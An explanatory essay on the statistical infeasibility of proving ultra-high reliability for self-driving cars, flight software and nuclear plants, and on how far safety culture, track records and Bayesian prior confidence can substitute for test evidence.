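# Safety culture as a substitute for statistical proof in safety-critical engineering

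## Why testing cannot show that accidents are rare enough

Safety-critical engineering is the design and operation of systems whose failure can kill people. Examples include aircraft flight controls, nuclear reactors, railway signals and, more recently, self-driving cars. The public expects these systems to fail very rarely, and for some of them the tolerable failure rate is so low that no feasible amount of testing before use could confirm it. Engineers call such a requirement "ultra-high reliability".

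Because testing cannot show that accidents are rare enough, regulators deciding whether a safety-critical system may enter service also look at the people who built it and will run it. They ask how carefully those people work, whether they report mistakes, and what they do when a safety problem threatens a deadline. Much of this falls under safety culture, meaning the shared values, habits and priorities that decide how an organisation acts when safety competes with other goals. Engineers disagree about how far a good safety culture can make up for missing statistical evidence, though they can calculate how much is missing with fairly simple arithmetic.

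### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. A trial can be a flight, a mile of driving or a single input to a computer. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

A tester who has seen n trials and no failures would like to claim that the true rate is below p. The danger is luck: a system with a rate of p or worse might have produced the same clean run. To make the claim with confidence C, the tester needs the chance of such a lucky run to be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal gives

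(1 − p)^n = 1 − C, and so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

When the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, so the required number of trials, n, is about 3/p. A tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below one in a thousand, and about three million to claim a rate below one in a million.

The 95% is easy to misread. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough. It means that a system that was not good enough would get through so many trials at most one time in twenty. (An actual probability takes a Bayesian analysis, which also counts how confident the tester was beforehand.)

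Safety engineers call a clean run like this failure-free operation. The 3/p figure is the best case, because with one failure the tester needs about 4.7/p trials to make the same claim. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure.

### Road deaths

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, and commercial robotaxis have driven far more since.

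The test remains impractical even at a lower confidence level. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, but at that level the same formula still gives about 64 million miles.

Companies promote self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, so doing no worse is also a modest claim. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, it would take about 5 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was lower than that of human drivers. A test of that length would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Raising the chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the 100-car fleet.

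Over those 11 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the safer cars about 99. The test needs a gap that large because chance alone easily moves totals of that size by ten in either direction. Over one billion miles, the expected deaths would be 11 and 9, too close to tell apart. Smaller improvements take even more miles to detect, and a 5% improvement needs 215 billion.

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
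|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The columns for injuries and crashes show much lower requirements, because testing works reasonably well for events that happen often. A developer can measure its crash rate in a reasonable time. But the driving data cannot show that few crashes means few deaths until there have been enough deaths to count.

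Even 11 billion miles is an optimistic estimate, because it treats the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A test that runs for decades would end by comparing the test cars with drivers and vehicles from decades earlier.

### Flight software

Aviation sets a far harder target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, uses a requirement from the strict end of the usual range, a one-in-a-billion (10^-9) chance of failure during a ten-hour mission.

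Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and its faults are present from the first day. A flight computer processes new inputs ten or more times a second, and a fault stays hidden until a flight happens to produce the combination that triggers it. Failures therefore look random from the outside, and the same statistics apply as for miles driven.

A one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours means an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. A single copy on test would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. Ten copies, about as many as budgets allow for such expensive equipment, would take some 114,000 years to produce one failure, and ten thousand copies would still take 114 years. One failure is too few for a confident estimate, and the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence needs three times as many hours.

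Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli found that about 1.3 years of testing would be enough for the same target if a system received one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test. At ten inputs a second, testing runs no faster than the flight, so it would again take a million years.

### Why fixing bugs does not close the gap

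When a program fails during testing, developers find the fault, remove it and carry on, so the program improves during the test. A statistical model fitted to this improvement can predict how good the final version will be, which seems to offer a way around the problem. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment in which researchers recorded how the failure rates of six programs fell as bugs were removed.

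In the program labelled A1, the chance of failure per input dropped from 0.98 at the first recorded stage to about 0.0008 at the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. The target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions is far lower. At ten inputs a second, it means a failure rate of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input, which the model predicts A1 would reach after 23 repairs.

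A bug has to cause a failure before anyone can fix it. If each remaining bug is about four times rarer than the one before, it also takes about four times as long to appear. The 23rd would cause a failure once in roughly 10^14 inputs and would take 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. All of these estimates rest on the generous assumption that a curve fitted to the first six bugs holds for the next seventeen.

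Another way around the problem is to have separate teams write several versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 10^12 executions. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found joint failures far more often than if the versions had failed independently. Their versions were not very reliable, so the experiment does not establish whether better software would fail independently. No test can establish that either. Butler and Finelli gave the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would overestimate the system's reliability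 by a factor of more than 300.

### Updates and new surroundings

All these calculations assume that the system will go into service in the same version and the same range of conditions as it was tested. When developers change the software, p may also change, by an amount that cannot be estimated from the old data. Even if the software stays the same, using it in snow after testing it on dry suburban streets makes some previously rare inputs common, and faults that had little effect in testing may have a larger one.

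Kalra and Paddock pointed out that verifying each change in an autonomous vehicle's performance would take many millions of miles of driving. If a new version were released every month, their fleet of 100 cars would log less than 2 million miles on each version, against the 275 million that the rule requires.

A long record in real use, which engineers call service experience, has the same weakness. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost altitude. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that Airbus's preliminary assessment pointed to a flight-control computer running its newest software version, in which intense solar radiation could corrupt critical data. Within a month, regulators had ordered changes on some 6,000 aircraft, about 60% of the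 A320-family jets in service. Most only needed to return to the previous version. The exact combination of factors behind the fault was still unclear then.

In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a thread on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, one contributor described what was surprising: "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The older version's record made going back to it a credible remedy, but gave no protection against a fault introduced by the update. An engineer who wants to apply an old record to a new version has to argue that the change did not affect safety, and that argument depends on how well the developers controlled and checked the change.

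### Where the term safety culture comes from

Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Engineers could accept a lower reliability requirement, or they could stop expecting experiments to show that a system meets the high one. The second option requires other grounds for confidence. When Butler and Finelli wrote, nuclear engineers were already calling one of these "safety culture".

The term "safety culture" came out of the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, when a Soviet reactor exploded during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reviewed the accident with Soviet experts that summer. In the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually cited as INSAG-1, the group traced the root cause to the "human element", noting that operators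 had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off safety systems. It concluded that plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as formal procedures. It asked for better training, audits to prevent complacency, and staff who stayed aware of the possible effects of any departure from procedure.

They did not define the term until five years later, when the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, described it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. The agency has since widened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019). Other bodies use other definitions. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several, including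 "the way we do things around here", and notes that none is universal. The INSAG wording describes a good safety culture, but in the more general sense every organisation has a safety culture, which may be poor.

In 1992 the IAEA's advisers had to correct their account of Chernobyl. INSAG-7, the revised report, acknowledged that their first report had relied on a Soviet version that blamed the operators almost entirely. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. The control rods also had a design fault that meant inserting them to shut the reactor down could, under some conditions, increase its power at first. Engineers had found this at another plant in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none. The advisers still held that the operators had acted badly, above all by altering the test plan on the spot, but they extended the charge of poor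 safety culture to the designers and regulators.

The 1983 discovery is a good example of what culture might contribute where testing cannot. People knew about the fault, and a better organisation would have acted on it. However, the verdict on culture stayed the same even after much of the evidence for it no longer held. A diagnosis that fits both versions of an accident may well be right, but it is hard to check, and even harder to use to predict accidents at a plant that has not had one.

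### Climate, process evidence and safety cases

INSAG's advisers expected everyone in the industry to read their description of safety culture and answer, "But this is what we do already". Attitudes are intangible, so the advisers looked for visible signs of them and suggested, among other things, talking to staff. One sample question was "Are procedures strictly followed even when quicker methods are available?"

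Most researchers measure safety culture indirectly, using questionnaires that ask staff how much priority safety gets. What staff report is called safety climate, and it is the usual stand-in for culture. For example, a survey might find that 80% of the technicians at a maintenance base agree that their manager would hold back an aircraft over a doubtful part. The survey doesn't measure the culture itself, which is what the manager actually does at two in the morning with passengers waiting.

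Process evidence is evidence about how people developed a system, not how the finished system behaves. One example is records showing that an engineer other than the author checked each change to a flight-control program. A company with a poor culture can produce such records too, if its reviewers sign off changes without examining them. This is why the IAEA advisers insisted that good practices are not enough when people apply them mechanically. Organisational evidence includes process evidence and whatever an assessor can learn about an organisation's culture, incident reporting and past record.

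A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A railway might prepare one for a new signalling computer on a particular line. Its main claim would be that dangerous failures will be rare enough, and the support would include a hazard analysis, test results, review records and the history of similar computers elsewhere. Suppose the target is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and ten of the computers have run for a year without a dangerous failure. By the zero-failure rule, those 87,600 hours support a claim of about one failure in 29,000 hours. The target is roughly 34,000 times stricter, so other kinds of evidence have to cover the difference.

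## The argument for deploying on the strength of safety culture

Koopman and Wagner (2020) make the most explicit argument for covering such a gap with organisational evidence in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. They argue that developers can only find out how safe a self-driving car is by putting large numbers of them on the road, but cannot justify doing that while they are so unsure how safe it is. They propose a way out that depends on the developer having a strong safety culture.

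### Positive Trust Balance

The proposal separates the expected level of safety from confidence in it. Suppose a developer's best estimate is that its cars will kill 0.8 people per 100 million miles, against 1.09 for human drivers, but the evidence is so limited that the true figure could be anywhere between 0.2 and 4. Under traditional safety engineering, the developer would not release the cars yet, because the first unit sold is expected to be safe enough without later changes. Under Positive Trust Balance, the developer may release them on the best estimate if it also commits to narrowing the range afterwards and fixing any problems it finds. The estimate and the commitment depend on testing, engineering rigour, feedback from the field and safety culture.

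Koopman and Wagner want as much testing as is practical. They give the example of ten billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, with ten million miles of road tests to check the results. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recordings. If there are fifty kinds of event that rare, about 18 will be missing, and cars in service will meet one of them every five or six million miles. If one in 17 of these encounters killed somebody, the missing events alone would give the cars the same death rate as human drivers.

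Engineering rigour means following established safety standards for the conventional parts of the car and avoiding known bad practice in the rest. One example of bad practice is accidentally training the car's machine-learning software on data meant for its safety tests, which would make the car look safer than it is.

Feedback has to work faster than a traditional recall, in which a manufacturer waits for a clear pattern of accidents. Crashes and deaths are lagging indicators, counts of harm that has already happened. Koopman and Wagner also want developers to watch leading indicators, measures meant to predict accidents. The most important are near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not. If near misses are much more common than crashes, a developer can remove the causes of many crashes before they happen.

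Developers can also use staged deployment, starting with a small pilot fleet and expanding it as its record of safe operation grows. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would cover about 22 million miles a year. Even if the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill two or three people a year.

Koopman and Wagner write that, in a safety culture, a developer must not set low goals for the first release because updates will fix the bugs, or neglect well-known practices for ordinary software because those for machine learning are still immature. Without the first rule, the argument from safety culture would justify releasing almost anything.

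In a February 2020 blog post on Positive Trust Balance, Koopman and Wagner compare their proposal for self-driving cars with how new aircraft are released. The aviation industry relies on thorough testing, good engineering and safety culture, rather than flying a new design for billions of hours before release to measure its crash rate. Developers of self-driving cars would do the same, and would also use feedback from the field to fill gaps in the training data.

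The comparison shows that society already accepts some dangerous machines without statistical proof, but not that culture makes them safe, since a new airliner also resembles older ones with long records. Self-driving cars are also harder to assess because, as Koopman and Wagner note, engineers cannot read a machine-learning design and trace each test back to an intention, as they can with conventional software.

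### The premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has six premises:

1. The safety target is too strict for any feasible test before release to confirm.
2. Only use at scale can supply the missing evidence.
3. Waiting costs lives, because the new system would replace something more dangerous.
4. Practicable testing and rigorous engineering can support a reasonable expectation that the system meets its target.
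5. After release, the developer will notice signs of danger and remove the causes before many people come to harm.
6. Outsiders can tell whether the developer's safety culture is good enough to make premises 4 and 5 believable.

If all six hold, a developer with a strong safety culture may release a system with less confidence than engineers would normally demand, in exchange for stricter monitoring afterwards.

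For road deaths, the arithmetic of testing settles premise 1 and nearly settles premise 2, so the disputes are about the rest. Premise 4 concerns prior confidence, which is the probability, before operational testing, that a system meets its target. The value of prior confidence can be calculated. Koopman and Wagner come close to premise 6 when they ask for a "transparent" safety culture. A regulator cannot use the argument without premise 6, because a good culture gives no grounds for a decision if nobody can tell it from a bad one.

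### Three jobs for safety culture

Safety culture is one of the four parts of Positive Trust Balance, but it has three roles in the argument, and each needs its own support.

Safety culture can serve as evidence that the developer built the system well. Engineers who check each other's work and admit mistakes probably leave fewer faults in it. To rely on this, an assessor needs data showing that organisations with better safety cultures build systems that fail less often. Such data are hardest to get for ultra-high reliability, where there are too few failures to compare. The assessor therefore has to find the pattern in more common failures and assume it extends to the rare ones.

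A strong safety culture is also a reason to believe the other evidence. If a team has trained its software on the test data, the results look excellent, and a regulator who sees only the results cannot tell. The regulator therefore has to judge whether the team would have noticed the mistake and reported it. Access to raw records would help, as would past cases in which the developer volunteered bad results. An independent tester with fresh data could do much of this checking without having to judge the developer's culture.

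Outsiders rarely get that kind of access. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020) describes how American developers published voluntary safety assessments that emphasized the positive, but kept private the safety measures they used in simulations and on test tracks.

The argument also relies on safety culture to guarantee that the developer will correct faults found later. That means predicting how people will behave when a repair is expensive and the fleet is already earning money. Chernobyl's chief designer promised to correct the control rods and never did. Careful design work is weak evidence that a developer will make such repairs. More relevant evidence would be that the company had once grounded its own fleet at a heavy cost, or that a regulator had the power to ground it. Even that would not guarantee future repairs, because managers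 and finances change.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith puts even more weight on the company. In *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, he asks how safe is safe enough before a deployment and answers, "Reasonable confidence that the developer is worthy of our trust". He advises regulators to look for early breaches of trust, such as hyperbolic claims, misrepresented evidence and a failure to update the technology. This test is practical because one clear breach can count heavily against a company. A young company's clean record means much less, since the company may never have had to choose between safety and money.

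### Measurement, processes and thresholds

In the RAND report *Safe Enough* (2020), Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues sort the ways of judging automated vehicles into measurement, processes and thresholds. Measurement includes crash rates and leading indicators. Processes are what the developer does, such as following technical standards. A threshold is a level of safety the car has to reach, such as that of an average human driver.

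In *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, a slide presentation of this work, Blumenthal called measurement the "gold standard but elusive" and described processes as compensating for its weaknesses. She listed safety culture under processes but Positive Trust Balance under thresholds, beside the rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. The argument for deployment uses evidence about processes to conclude that a car has probably reached a threshold, with too little measurement to confirm it.

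RAND had been more cautious two years earlier, when *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) left processes out of its framework, partly because they affect safety only indirectly. Uber's self-driving division requested both reports, according to RAND's summary of *Safe Enough*. A developer has an interest in what regulators and the public might accept in place of crash data.

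In a survey that Blumenthal reported, members of an American consumer panel used eight sources of information to judge whether automated vehicles were safe. Crash rates influenced them most and the company's own position least. This suggests that a company vouching for its own safety culture will persuade few people, though the answers do not show which evidence is best.

### The cost of waiting

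The case for premise 3 comes from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled early and late introduction of self-driving cars across 500 possible futures. In one example, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators require nearly perfect cars, delaying the launch to 2040, the total is 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they examined, and over the near term in most of them.

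Early release saves more lives partly because the cars are in use for twenty more years, and partly because the model assumes they improve faster the more they drive. But the example also assumes they are 10% safer on the first day. As Koopman and Wagner point out, Kalra and Groves treated safety at release as perfectly known. No feasible test before release could confirm such a small improvement. Kalra acknowledged the problem, asking how anyone could know that cars had reached a given level of safety before they were in wide use.

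The harm of waiting therefore cannot make up for weak evidence of safety. Delay leads to more deaths only if the cars are safer than human drivers, or soon will be, which premises 4 and 5 are supposed to establish. If the cars are more dangerous at first and the developer is slow to improve them, delay saves lives. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the cars should probably be released when their safety is somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver's and nearly perfect.

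Koopman himself has since objected to relying on net lives saved. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue against premise 3 on the grounds that early release may expose today's road users to extra danger to make future ones safer. They call this tradeoff ethically controversial and question how heavily to discount benefits that are distant and may never arrive.

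Self-driving cars also raise a difficulty for premise 5. Feedback works best when failures happen one at a time and give some warning. But every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the developer withdraws it. A bad human driver endangers the people nearby but does not make thousands of other drivers worse.

### High-reliability organisations

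Research on "high-reliability organisations" offers a reason to think that culture can partly substitute for statistical proof. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began this research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s to learn how some organisations ran dangerous, complicated operations with so few disasters. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

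Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that almost the whole crew of an aircraft carrier changed every forty months or so, and that many of the newcomers were very young. Such turnover and inexperience might be expected to make a flight deck unreliable, but several habits seemed to compensate. Training was continuous, and experienced petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and was not punished for being wrong.

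Crews also checked each other constantly. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, four engines below deck control the cables that stop it, and crews must set each engine for the aircraft's weight. Up to a dozen people might listen as others repeated the settings aloud. The USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. By the zero-failure rule, that record supports a claim of about one loss in 330,000 settings. Experienced crew members recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million.

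This is the theory's best support for premise 5, since it shows people catching errors before they cause harm. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training period to save money, the researchers judged the risks to be visibly higher.

Yet the researchers could tell that the carriers were reliable because crews repeated the same tasks hundreds of thousands of times. A developer about to release a new system has no such record. The crews had also inherited decades of lessons, and Rochlin and colleagues described the Navy's written guidelines as a book of historical errors. The researchers expected the Soviet navy, which was then fitting out a large carrier and had no experience of running one, to lose lives while it learned.

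The studies also can't show how much of the record was due to culture. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But the Navy also adopted angled flight decks, better landing aids and radar control after the Second World War. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field starts with organisations that researchers already believe are reliable or should be. Without similar studies of unreliable organisations, nobody can tell whether they had the same habits.

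Roberts also concedes that the original team studied only parts of larger organisations. Diablo Canyon belonged to the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, whose gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. A regulator who judged the company by its nuclear plant's culture would have learned little about its pipelines.

### Normal accidents

The Berkeley researchers were responding to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Extra safeguards may not help, because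 each one adds parts that can interact.

This challenges premise 4, because careful engineers cannot remove a combination of failures that they cannot imagine. It also weakens premise 5, since near misses are useful warnings only if the next accident resembles them. Still, Perrow and the Berkeley team could both be right, because accidents can be inevitable in the long run and still very rare. The decision to deploy depends on how rare they are, and neither theory provides an estimate.

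The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the organisations that controlled American nuclear weapons. They seemed an ideal case for the optimists because they had strict discipline, several layers of safeguards and no accidental nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan described a long series of near-accidents at these organisations. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Staff discovered the mistake in time to stop them.

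The alarm at Volk Field was itself a safeguard, which fits Perrow's warning. Sagan's deeper objection is to premise 5. He found that the military often failed to learn from such events, because the people who knew most about them had reason to protect themselves and their units from blame. This also undermines premise 6, since outsiders saw the clean record long before they could learn about the near misses.

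## How much organisational evidence is worth in probability terms

An assessor can estimate how far a developer's good habits make up for missing tests by basing a prior confidence on those habits and updating it with Bayes' theorem as test results come in.

The classical statistics behind the 275-million-mile requirement have no such starting point. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety*, pointed out that if two programs pass the same number of tests, classical statistics supports the same claim for both, even if leading professionals wrote one and unskilled amateurs wrote the other. They compared two imaginary development processes, with a requirement of no more than one failure in 10,000 uses. Software from the mediocre process had a 21% chance of missing the requirement before testing, and a 5% chance after passing 10,000 tests. For software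 from the better process, the chance fell from 5% to 1%, so the better process was worth about 10,000 tests. But Strigini and Fenton made up the starting figures as an illustration, and a real assessor would need a source for them.

### A developer's track record

One place to look is the developer's past projects. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much confidence an unbroken run of successes can justify. A success here means that the finished product really did achieve its ultra-high reliability. If every project has the same unknown chance of success, and the assessor begins with no idea what that chance is, then after n successes in n projects the expected chance that the next one succeeds is

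(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Eight successes without a failure give a probability of 0.9, and eighteen give 0.95. Reaching 0.99 takes 98, which is more comparable projects than most developers will ever complete. A single failure among eight projects lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, which doubles the remaining doubt.

Littlewood and Strigini thought even these figures were probably optimistic. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but engineers have no measure of similarity between software projects. They cannot measure, for example, how closely building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry out the pilot's commands. Safety culture also matters, because a company that has lost its experienced engineers or started to rush its reviews is arguably no longer using the process that produced its earlier successes.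 An assessor who notices the change has a reason to discount the record but no formula for how much to discount it.

An assessor also has to know that each past project succeeded, and a product that has not failed yet may have avoided failure only by luck. Littlewood and Strigini found that promoters of software development methods often made strong claims for those methods, with little quantitative evidence that the resulting products had met such targets.

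### Exchanging confidence for miles

Bayes' theorem requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, rather than a single number for prior confidence. Nobody can justify that much detail for a new system, and when testing produces few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of distribution can decide the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by having the assessor state only the beliefs he or she can defend, then finding the least favourable distribution that fits them.

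Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that a car's death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering target, ε. The regulator wants to know whether the rate is within a looser limit, p, after n miles without a death. In the worst case, a car that meets the target only just meets it, and a car that misses the target has a death rate just above p. That makes it unacceptable, but as hard as possible to catch. The confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least about

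θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The numerator is the probability that the car is good and drives n miles without killing anyone. The denominator adds to this the probability that the car is bad and does the same by luck.

In the example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundred times lower. If θ is 0.9, 95% confidence that the car is no more dangerous than human drivers requires 69 million miles without a death, compared with 476 million if θ is 0.1.

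A θ of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets its target, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to slightly more than double the odds. A car just above the limit would have slightly more than an even chance of killing somebody within 69 million miles, so driving that far without a death is enough to reach 95% confidence.

A perfect record of n projects gives odds of n + 1 to 1, so the two formulas combine easily:

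| Past projects, all successful | Prior confidence θ | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 273 million |
| 1 | 0.67 | 209 million |
| 4 | 0.83 | 124 million |
| 8 | 0.9 | 69 million |
| 18 | 0.95 | 0 |

The first row almost matches the classical 275 million miles, so the break-even point is close to θ = 0.5. Below that, doubts about the developer make the test longer than the classical one. At θ = 0.95 the assessor already has the confidence the test was meant to provide, so the car needs no test miles and the case for its safety depends entirely on the reasons for choosing 0.95.

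Eight successful projects would cut the test for Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars from twelve and a half years to about three. But the target here is one death in 9.2 billion miles. By the zero-failure rule, confirming that one earlier model met it would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Confirming all eight would take 220 billion, 800 times the length of the test that their record was supposed to shorten. If the assessor were only 90% sure of each success, the expected number of successes would fall to 7.2, which would lower θ to 0.82 and raise the required test to 132 million miles.

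A less ambitious target makes the record easier to check. If ε is half the human death rate, a θ of 0.9 still reduces the test to 137 million miles, and confirming each earlier model takes 550 million miles, or 4.4 billion for eight models. A manufacturer with several automated models in wide use might eventually have such a record, but a new company could not.

Prior confidence also makes the first death more damaging. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor has said only that a good car kills at most once in 9.2 billion miles, so the worst case allows for good cars that almost never kill anyone. A death is then strong evidence that this car is not a good one. The size of the increase depends on the lowest death rate the assessor considers physically possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in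 10^15 miles.

### What evidence about culture would have to show

The same arithmetic lets us compare evidence about culture with miles driven. In the example above, every 64 million miles without a death doubles the odds that the car meets the target. A fact about the developer also doubles the odds if it is twice as common among developers whose cars meet the target as among those whose cars do not.

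Suppose an auditor finds that test drivers at a company regularly halt trials over safety concerns without being punished. If this is twice as common at companies with good cars as at companies with bad ones, it is worth 64 million miles. If it is ten times as common, it is worth 213 million. If it is equally common at both, it is worth nothing as evidence about the car. The assessor also has to avoid counting the same thing twice. Frank incident reports and thorough design reviews may both come from the same diligent managers, in which case the second adds little to the first.

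Nobody has measured these ratios for self-driving cars, and doing so would require many developers whose cars' true death rates were already known. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead taking similar systems that passed similar checks, finding the fraction that proved sound after long use, and reducing it somewhat to be cautious about the data. Yet in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that engineers were still not collecting this kind of evidence, such as how often a property they had "proved" of a program turned out to be false.

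Some of the prior confidence could come from the design. Zhao and colleagues note that many self-driving cars have a separate safety system that does only something simple, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers may be able to verify such a system by conventional methods, unlike the machine-learning software that drives the car. An assessor would then need evidence of a good safety culture mainly as a reason to believe the verification.

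Testing does little to strengthen a weak prior when the target is very strict. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 examples, an assessor wants to conclude, after a test of only a thousand hours, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The assessor would have to believe before the test that the chance was about 46%, because the test adds only about four percentage points.

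### When the safety claim is wrong

A regulator who is 95% confident that a car is safe still accepts a 5% chance that it isn't. If an unsafe car would be a hundred times as dangerous as a human driver, the expected death rate is at least five times the human one, even if a safe car would be nearly perfect. The zero in the last row of the table is therefore misleading. Even a short test would be valuable, because cars that dangerous would almost certainly kill somebody within ten million miles. Since test miles can expose terrible systems, organisational evidence is needed mainly to rule out the moderately bad ones that tests miss.

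Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, makes this point with airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified types have an accident risk of at most 10^-7 per flight, but 10% turn out to be much worse, at 10^-2. A passenger on a new type, with no further information, accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3 per flight.

That is 10,000 times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The percentages are hypothetical, but stricter ones leave the same problem. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim of 10^-9 that has a 99% chance of being right. If the risk could be as high as 10^-3 when the claim is wrong, the overall bound is still about 10^-5. Improving the claim from 10^-9 to 10^-10 would leave the bound almost unchanged. To lower it,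 engineers would have to make the claim less likely to be wrong, or limit how high the risk could be if it were.

A backup claim reduces the risk that remains if the main claim is wrong. In Strigini's example, an engineer might argue that even if the main claim of 10^-7 is wrong, other facts about the aircraft still support 10^-4. This lowers the passenger's risk from 10^-3 to about 10^-5. Strigini observes that regulators like to see such material and argues that they are right to, although it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, found that evidence for even modest fallback claims can improve the bounds for early operation.

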